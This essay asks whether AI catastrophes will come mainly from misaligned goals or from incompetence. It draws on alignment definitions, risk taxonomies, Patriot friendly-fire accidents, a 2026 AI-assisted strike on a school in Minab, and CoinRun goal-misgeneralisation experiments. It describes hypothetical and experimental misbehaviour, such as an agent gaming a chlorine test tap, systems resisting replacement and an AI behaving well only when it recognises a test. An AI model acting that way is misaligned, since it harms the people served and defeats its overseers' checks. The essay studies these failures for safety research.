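# Will AI catastrophes come mainly from misaligned goals or from incompetence and accidents?

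## What counts as a failure of goals and what as a failure of competence

AI safety researchers disagree about where the worst unintended harm from AI will come from. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want, mostly expect it from capable systems that pursue other goals. Reliability engineers and safety scientists expect it from systems that misread their inputs, fail under unfamiliar conditions or have operators who trust them too much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor lean toward this second view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The answer affects where effort should go, because a remedy for one problem, such as a spare sensor or a method for identifying a system's goals, does little about the other.

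A failure of goals and a failure of competence can look identical from the outside. Suppose a water company has an AI agent run a treatment plant at night. The agent is a program that reads the sensors and sets the chlorine dose by itself. One night it cuts the dose, and within days four thousand people are ill.

In one version of the story, the company trained the agent by rewarding it whenever a test tap at the plant gate showed enough chlorine, and the agent came to aim at that reading. It finds that injecting a little chlorine just upstream of the tap keeps the reading in range, and its model of the pipes correctly predicts that the town will get almost no chlorine. In the other version, the agent aims at safe water, as the company wants. Slime on a sensor makes the reading too high, so the agent concludes that the water contains too much chlorine and lowers the dose to protect the customers.

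The tap story describes a goal failure, in which harm arises because a system is trying to do something its developers or users do not want. The slime story describes a competence failure, in which the system tries to do what they want but lacks the knowledge, skill or reliability to do it. Both are accidents in the sense that no person intended the harm, but they need different fixes. A second sensor, or an agent clever enough to suspect the first one, would have prevented the slime disaster. In the tap story, a cleverer agent would only be better able to game a second tap as well.

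### Christiano's definition and its critics

Most of the later discussion goes back to *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, a short post by Paul Christiano (2018), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. He calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", a property he later settled on calling intent alignment. The definition concerns only motives, so an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to see that H would mind it. It can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

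In Christiano's example, A buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because A is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. By the same reasoning, an agent at the waterworks that sincerely believed its owners cared only about the test tap would be aligned but badly mistaken.

The post concedes that the definition is very imprecise. Nobody knows exactly how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine-learning system. The motive can't be inferred from the training objective, because a system optimised for a goal may not pursue it. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not try to maximise it. For very weak systems, the question of motive may have no meaning.

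Christiano says he singles out motives because the broader definitions include many problems that are much less urgent and that probably call for quite different techniques. His post contains little argument for the difference in urgency, but he made a fuller case in a later interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Filan asked why a misaligned system should be so much worse than a bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was fair but changed the numbers. He imagined ten bad employees for every human being, doing nearly all of the world's mental work and, unless people took great care, running most of the militaries that matter. People could not easily take the work back, because they would have nobody comparably efficient to give it to and the systems could by then control the means of reassigning it. Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future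 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, after accounting for the chance that alignment succeeds.

The argument depends on the employees having purposes of their own. Ten incompetent but well-meaning employees per person would also do a great deal of damage, though they would help to clean it up and would not resist being replaced. This is a good reason to think that goal failures are harder to reverse, but it does not show which kind of failure will happen more often, or which will first be large enough to count as a catastrophe.

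Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, restated the proposal in a comment as splitting the problem in two: first get a system that tries to do what people want, then make it competent enough to succeed. One critic in the discussion replied that a competence failure could involve sophisticated planning. A well-intentioned agent could make a mistake early in its reasoning and build an elaborate plan on it, with catastrophic results for the user. In the critic's exotic example, an agent becomes convinced that its world is a simulation, mispredicts on that basis what its user would approve, and takes an irreversible step. The response was that this is possible in theory but would be quite surprising, especially if developers specifically train systems to accept correction, and that an agent that could foresee the user's "no" and went ahead anyway would hardly qualify as aligned. The critic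 took this as a concession, since it added willingness to accept correction as a requirement alongside good intentions. The critic also argued that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the damage is great and the remedy takes long to find.

A more ordinary example from the same exchange is a bigger problem for the definition. Some systems infer what people want from how they behave. If such a system starts from false assumptions about human behaviour, it may infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue it with skill. It is then trying to do what the user wants while optimising for something the user does not want at all. The critic asked where being wrong about the user's wishes ends and pursuing something unrelated begins, and the definition does not make this clear. Another commenter accepted the distinction but disputed the priorities, because helping people understand their own values and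 protecting those values from manipulation would then count as "competence" problems, though they may be just as urgent.

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, adopts Christiano's definition in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He argues that a highly capable system will probably understand what people mean, but worries that understanding an instruction gives it no motive to follow it. On this view, systems will make the apples-and-oranges mistake less often as they improve, but a system that knows the person prefers oranges may still buy apples. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) applies the distinction between goals and competence to systems in conditions unlike their training. Such a system may lose its skill and act ineptly, or it may stay skilful and pursue an unintended goal. Researchers call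 the second failure goal misgeneralisation.

### A test that does not depend on motives

In *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike (2022), who led alignment work at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, proposes a test that does not depend on what a system is trying to do. A system that has not done the intended task has a capability problem if it could not have done the task, and an alignment problem if it did not do the task as well as it could. It can have both. His everyday examples of misalignment are deliberately minor, such as a computer that restarts without saving an open file or a company that sends promotional emails nobody signed up for. These systems could clearly behave better, but they are usually not working against anyone and are, in Leike's words, "just playing a different game".

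It is hard to prove that a system could have done what it did not do. A caller whose question goes unanswered cannot tell whether the customer service agent doesn't know the answer or has orders from the employer to withhold it. An experiment can sometimes distinguish the two. Leike points to the analysis of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that Codex wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when the prompt was clean. Codex could write the better code but didn't when the prompt was buggy, because it had learned to continue text in the style it found rather than to write code that runs.

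At the waterworks, investigators would have to rerun the agent on the same night's sensor readings, with some change that gave it a reason to do its best. If it then dosed the water correctly, the failure was one of alignment. Such a change is difficult to find, and more so as tasks get harder. Leike uses the phrase "hard problem of alignment" only for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, where a system might mislead its assessors in ways they cannot easily detect.

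Leike's distinction also differs from the everyday one. The post lists not making things up among the unspoken intentions that language models violate. Under Leike's test, an invented legal citation is an alignment failure if the model was able to tell that the case did not exist, even though it looks like a textbook competence failure. Counts of past incidents of each kind therefore depend a good deal on who classifies them.

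### Where the main classifications draw the line

Most official and academic lists of AI risks were not drawn up to separate failures of goals from failures of competence, and several put both in the same category. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. Its list runs from reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, to simple failure under unfamiliar conditions. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) keeps accidents and misuse as categories and adds structural risk, which is harm that comes from the way a technology changes the environment in which people act. For instance, it might make a competition look winner-take-all or sharpen the trade-off between a system's safety and its performance.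 Structural harm does not require a faulty system or anyone with bad intentions.

Later schemes separate the two failures. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, lists malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Organizational risks cover accidents like those in nuclear power and chemical plants, while rogue AIs are systems that pursue their own goals outside human control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Shah had recast Christiano's definition seven years earlier, and the new scheme still distinguishes motivation from competence. Under this scheme, an AI system that knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend is misaligned. An agent that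 overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake.

Google DeepMind's test and Christiano's definition can classify the same failure differently. A cruder agent at the waterworks might aim at the tap reading and have no model of the town. It is misaligned on Christiano's definition because it is not trying to provide safe water, but on Google DeepMind's test it has made a mistake because it does not know that it is harming anyone.

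Governments have shown less interest in the distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired on behalf of some thirty countries, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts both unreliable systems and loss of control as malfunctions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 grew out of product-safety law and sorts AI systems by use. A system that serves as a safety component in a public water supply counts as high-risk whatever its goals, and its provider must meet requirements on accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act discusses alignment with human intent mainly in its preamble, where it describes possible dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

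| Classification | Its headings | Where a goal failure goes | Where a competence failure goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents, as against misuse | Accidents | Accidents |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Accidents, misuse, structure | Accidents | Accidents |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs | Rogue AIs | Mostly organizational risks |
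| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Misalignment, if the system knows of the harm | Mistakes |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunctions (loss of control) | Malfunctions (reliability) |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Levels of risk by use, with extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | No heading of its own | No heading of its own; robustness duties for high-risk uses |

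The product-safety approach has some merit. The agent's aim makes no difference to the people who drank the water, and a regulator can check a dose far more easily than a motive. But the checks also rely on readings, so an agent that games readings may pass them.

### Krueger and Critch against the single faulty system

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to "accident", the most common heading of all. Krueger argues that the word makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so excuses the people who built and deployed the system, when the risk was painfully obvious and they did not take it seriously enough. "Misuse", in Krueger's view, wrongly suggests a villain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival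 or long-term future) in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger compares the problem to climate change and argues that we should expect reckless deployment of any technology whose harms fall on outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. On this view, the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural.

Part of the disagreement that followed was about the word "accident". Shah answered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas calling a failure "structural" seems to excuse everyone. Krueger partly agreed, but feared that talk of accidents leads people to think the solution is for developers to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. The word "accident" does no harm if it means only that nobody intended the outcome and leaves open who is to blame.

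Krueger and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also disagreed about substance. Byrnes wanted to distinguish an AI doing what its designers specifically intended from an AI doing what they never wanted, and said newcomers keep assuming that the discussion is about people who want to kill everyone. Krueger replied that even this distinction assumes a single "AGI code" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) and a single group running it, which rules out many of the ways things could go wrong. Byrnes himself gave an example that fits neither category. Two countries at war each have an AI that helps its generals win, as the generals wish, and together the two systems kill everybody. Both writers ended up agreeing that accident versus misuse is a poor way to divide existential risk, but they still disagreed about whether cases without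 a clear culprit are central or marginal.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, had worked on the same problem with Krueger. Their *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) points out that alignment research mostly studies one person or group delegating to one AI system, while the world will contain many of each. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells a story set in such a world. Companies hand over more and more of their functions to AI, including management, and trade with one another too fast for people to follow. Any firm that slows down loses out to its competitors. Together, the firms eventually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Replacing any one system would not help, because another would take over its role.

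A follower of Christiano could reply that an AI which really tried to do what its owners wanted would not let them die of thirst for quarterly growth. It would warn them and help them negotiate a way out. That is a fair reply if owners can still act on warnings, but it is less reassuring in the water company's case. Suppose the company dismissed its night engineers because a rival had underbid it, although the agent had advised against this. The agent then has no wrong goal and makes no avoidable error, but nobody is there to notice when the slime grows on the sensor.

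### How 272 experts rated the two risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that listed failures of goals and failures of competence as separate risks. In a Delphi study, participants answer a survey in several rounds, see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, each rating only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. One risk was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, which was defined to include reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. Another was lack of capability or robustness, meaning systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions. For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic",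 began at about a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of loss.

The panel gave AI pursuing its own goals a 9 percent chance of causing catastrophe with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures in place, down from about 17 percent without them. Lack of capability or robustness was not among the five risks that stayed above 10 percent despite countermeasures, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 percent, so its figure was between 5 and 10 percent. With countermeasures, the experts' estimates for the two failures therefore differed by at most a few points.

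Neither AI pursuing its own goals nor AI lacking robustness made the top five for average severity. The first result is a little odd, since false information did make the top five with only a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe under existing practices. Misaligned AI could rank lower only if the experts also put more weight on mild outcomes for it than they did for false information. Saeri and colleagues list misalignment among the risks the panel disagreed on most, because there is no historical record to go by. Some participants doubted that present systems have goals at all. One expected many small misalignments in narrow commercial agents, causing tangible economic damage, rather than a single superintelligence. On robustness, one participant thought catastrophe was possible if national infrastructure or defence systems came to depend on fragile AI components without a backup.

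These percentages are opinions, probably those of worried people. Some of the experts volunteered, they rated risks in their own specialities, and earlier research found that specialists give extreme outcomes much higher odds than practised forecasters do. The categories also make it hard to separate failures of goals from failures of competence. The experts gave the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5 percent under existing practices, to AI possessing dangerous capabilities, a category that includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and simple system failure. They gave 16.6 percent to competitive dynamics, the race between developers that Krueger and Critch worry about, which is almost the same as the figure for AI pursuing its own goals.

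## Military accidents with automated systems, and the case for reliability

Accident inquiries are firmer evidence than expert estimates, at least about failures of competence. Armed forces have had weapons that can fire with very little human involvement since the 1980s. When such a weapon kills the wrong people, investigators can often reconstruct what the machine registered, what its operators saw and how long they had to act. One of the best documented examples is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members.

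### How Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its main job in 2003 was to intercept ballistic missiles, but crews could also use it to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

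Shortly before midnight on 22 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards an air base in Kuwait when the computer of a nearby battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), attributes the misclassification to criteria that covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, not just those expected from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery also sent a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer.

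The crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider view of the air traffic. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed the aircraft's pilot and navigator. The British board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

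The Tornado's crew did not know that anything was wrong either. The board thought the aircraft most likely sent no identification reply because the equipment had lost power, a fault that set off no cockpit warning. There was a procedure for flying home without identification, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the fault. The board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the training and a flight route that took no account of the Patriots' positions. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". Brookings' later analysis, *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss. This seems too strong, since the board found that a working identification reply would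 have prevented the classification.

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted to check each target again before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this precaution contributed to the second accident. Electromagnetic interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, readying the launchers allowed them to fire. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight, found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

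An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put more weight on the system as a whole in its review of Patriot's performance. The encrypted identification system had worked poorly in many exercises, and nobody had fixed it. Batteries had little contact with the rest of the air-defence network. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were 9 ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition flights. With 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so an error rate of one in a million would have been enough to cause a few shootdowns.

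The same review called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and intercepted eight or nine of them. But two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Both shootdowns were failures of competence, since the system was meant to stop missiles but could not reliably identify them.

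The Army had reason to expect this. According to Hawley, Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and radar tracks are ambiguous. Early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the first instructions told units not to use it. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust it despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army also cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers in 1992, and after the shootdowns one of the Army's investigators said Hawley had predicted everything that happened.

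### Normal accidents and system safety

Hawley calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that systems with two properties will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. The first property is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, in which steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot interrupt the sequence once it starts.

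The Tornado's loss meets both conditions. A dead power supply in an aircraft, a late shipment of radios and a worldwide catalogue of missile profiles were unrelated until they combined on one screen, and the crew then had a minute to work out what was happening. The second shootdown illustrates a more awkward part of Perrow's theory, that safety measures can add to the complexity. Commanders had put the launchers on standby, which gave an ordinary order a second meaning that the officer either did not know or forgot.

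Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is less fatalistic. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Whoever controls a process, whether a person or a computer, needs a goal, a means of acting, feedback, and a model of what is happening. Accidents mostly occur when that model stops matching reality, so investigators should ask why it did and why nobody higher up prevented it. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis Leveson supervised, applies this method to the Tornado shootdown. The battery crew thought they faced a missile, and the aircrew thought their identification equipment worked. Battalion headquarters let the battery operate with a single means of identifying aircraft, perhaps because it assumed one was enough. It could also have radioed the crew to narrow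 the classification criteria by hand, but did not. Further up, the air and land commands had liaison officers with each other but still failed to coordinate flight paths with missile sites.

Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, because parts that all work can still interact dangerously. In the Tornado case, few parts other than the identification equipment were broken. The computer applied its criteria and the missile hit what the crew fired at, so a more reliable missile would only have been more likely to hit the Tornado.

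The two theories suggest different remedies. Perrow thought that society should give up a few technologies, including nuclear power, while Leveson holds that drift towards danger is predictable and that good design can prevent it. Hawley's view is between these two. Air traffic control and nuclear submarines show that organisations can run dangerous systems well, but Hawley judges that Patriot units never reached that standard. The Center for AI Safety discusses many of the same problems under "organisational risks".

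The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which is sensible but hard to achieve because people are poor at supervising machines that rarely go wrong. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". US policy had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley found that in practice this could mean little more than having someone sit at the console. The human oversight that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk civilian systems could weaken in the same way. The Army changed its training after 2003, but in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

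### The strike on the school in Minab

A more recent case killed far more people, and much about it is still unsettled. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, more than 100 of them children under 12. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but satellite images show that a wall separating them went up between 2013 and 2016. The public evidence points strongly to an American strike, but the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by September, and the Pentagon had not released its inquiry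 by late November.

US forces also relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence data and helps staff choose targets and plan strikes. Maven's contribution to this strike is much less clear.

Most press reports agree that the intelligence was outdated. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed but recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, as cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officials reviewed the building several times later, but nobody updated the database. Sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

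Accounts of the AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected ordinary human error. By September, officials were describing over-reliance on AI as one of the inquiry's findings. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to American coverage relayed in a Chinese-language report by 凤凰网 (Phoenix News) in September 2026. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. It has also said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

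Both sides could be right, because the software may have done everything Palantir sold it to do while officers relied on it for a check it did not perform. In that case, in Leveson's terms, nobody was responsible for the check, and each side thought the other was. Nothing in the reports suggests that the system had a goal of its own.

The underlying mistake does not require AI. TRT World recalls that in 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three people. In the Iran school strike, AI may have made the mistake harder to catch by speeding up the work. Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people shared the work. Former officials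 told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that such systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

Minab fits Perrow's account less well than Patriot does. The Patriot crew had only a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming at them. The school at Minab was a fixed building, the analyst's note was nearly seven years old, and there was time to spend another day checking the site. If the press reports are right, commanders made the process tightly coupled by choosing its pace.

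### How a local error could become a flash war

Neither case was a catastrophe on the scale that AI safety researchers usually discuss. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, describes how a similar error could lead to one. A "flash war" would be the military equivalent of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the same afternoon, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. In a crisis, one country's automated system could misread a movement or a false track and fire. The other country's system would detect an attack and return fire under its own rules, which the first system would treat as confirmation of an attack. The exchange could grow through several rounds before either government understood how it began.

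After the flash crash, regulators tightened the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. No authority can halt a war for both sides. Rivals also cannot test their systems together beforehand, because each keeps its software secret. Scharre pointed out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a flaw in an autonomous weapon may be present in every copy, and that such a weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until someone stopped it or it ran out of ammunition.

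After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and there were no more Patriot launches in that war. This worked because there was time between the errors and the victims were not shooting back, conditions that would be missing in the scenario above.

A flash war remains hypothetical. For one to cause a catastrophe, both sides would need to have given machines the authority to fire, and the exchange would have to draw in nuclear weapons or start a war that people then chose to continue. But this could happen without any system having a wrong goal. Like Byrnes's example of the two warring countries, it is a structural risk, and making each side's system better at winning would not remove it.

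### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published, explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. They expect accidents with civilian AI to follow the pattern of accidents with cars, aircraft and factories. Companies have the main responsibility for preventing them, customers and courts punish companies that fail, and regulators step in where this isn't enough. Their best example is self-driving cars. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and the more cautious Waymo leads the market. They admit that this works less well for social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product. It might also fail if one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device.

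They do not think a person should approve every decision, because that person either starts approving decisions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from system safety and computer security, such as fail-safes, automatic circuit breakers, continuous monitoring, and giving each system access only to what it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they consider, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is, as better measurements settled whether a recently discovered asteroid would hit the earth. Their main argument is that organisations won't trust a system with major jobs until it has performed well in minor ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner asked for them "as quickly as possible", its owner would soon stop using it. They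 treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on by testing systems and examining their internals.

Kapoor and Narayanan's general remedy is resilience, meaning defences spread across society that limit the damage whatever its source. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) defends it against proposals to restrict which models companies may release. The paper argues that such restrictions depend on a single chokepoint and that rivals can match leading models within months. Resilience also makes it less important to know why a system failed. At the waterworks, a laboratory that tested water from people's homes would have caught both the agent that gamed the test tap and the agent with slime on its sensor.

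Other critics of the focus on misaligned superintelligence have different reasons. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and long Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks safety is an engineering problem that better designs will solve. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared making AI safe to the gradual refinement that made jet engines reliable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is much more worried. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he warned about mediocre systems that are unreliable but widely deployed, since a system does not have to be very intelligent to do great damage if people give it enough power. Deborah Raji and colleagues object to the emphasis on the future. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), they argue that debates about AI ethics too often assume that deployed systems work, when many do not and already hurt people. For example, a hospital tool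 that Narayanan and Kapoor describe missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

The most serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their remedies assume people will notice failures and be able to correct them in time. The laboratory at the waterworks helps only if its results arrive before the town falls ill and someone can still take over the dosing. Patriot is a discouraging precedent, even though they exclude military systems. It had earned trust before the Army relied on it in 2003, but in a different war. The Army also had near misses, poor exercise results and Hawley's paper to learn from, and its first correction after the Tornado accident helped to cause the next one. At Minab, someone had noticed the problem years earlier. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, complains that no rule obliges the Pentagon to pause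 and submit to an independent audit, even after grave civilian harm.

Patriot also could not hide its faults, whereas an AI system that behaved well because it recognised a test would pass the minor jobs meant to expose its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a circuit breaker does not depend on anyone's alertness, and that several independent defences are harder to defeat than one. But people have to build these defences first, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain that governments have been reluctant to invest in them. The Air Force did stop the Patriot shootdowns, after three deaths. Learning from accidents is tolerable when the first ones are small and the system does not resist correction, and alignment researchers doubt that either condition will hold for much more capable AI.

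## Experiments on whether AI errors come from wrong goals or from inconsistency

None of the military accidents is an example of a machine pursuing a wrong goal. Researchers have deliberately produced examples in systems small enough that they know exactly what they rewarded and can change one thing at a time. The best-known example comes from a video game.

### The agent that ignored the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was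 at the far right, next to a wall. The layout changed from level to level, so the agent could not memorise a route, and it learned to reach the coin reliably.

Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward exactly matched what the researchers wanted, but the agent had learned to go right, which in training always led to the coin.

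This is goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skill and lost only the intended goal. The same game can also produce capability misgeneralisation. When Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the agent's visual input, it could no longer play competently. The agent may miss the coin in both cases, so the score alone is not enough to tell which failure occurred.

A program this simple may not have a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues checked by making the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but all 114 times this one reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test that compares two explanations of an observed path τ. The path has probability p_agt(τ) if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) if it comes from a mechanism with no goal. A system that scores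 badly in a new environment shows goal misgeneralisation if p_agt(τ) is larger on average.

In a small grid world, the test assigned a probability of 0.9999 to being goal-directed for a program that kept walking to the place where the goal used to be. It assigned 0.07 to a program that had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started from a different square. The test makes the distinction precise, but it is hard to apply because the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

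More varied training largely corrected the CoinRun agent's behavior. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result, and more randomness helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Measuring the failure requires some care because an agent running right will often hit a coin by chance. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59 percent of the altered levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent.

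A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large. This fix also requires developers to know which two things have been occurring together in training. Engineers at the waterworks could train the agent on cases where the water at the test tap differs from the water at the town's taps, but only if they had thought of that possibility.

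Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a failure of capability, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one risks only accidents. The Patriot shootdowns were accidents of that kind, so this argument is about how bad the worst case could be. Experiments in CoinRun cannot show how often goal misgeneralisation occurs in large models.

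### From a survey to a measure of inconsistency

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that such failures would be rare in very capable systems. He argued that people who fear misaligned superintelligence assume a smarter AI will pursue its goals more consistently. He doubted this because humans are clever and still a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. He had five scientists rank 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, or roughly how well a single fixed goal could explain each one's behaviour. Within each category, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent.

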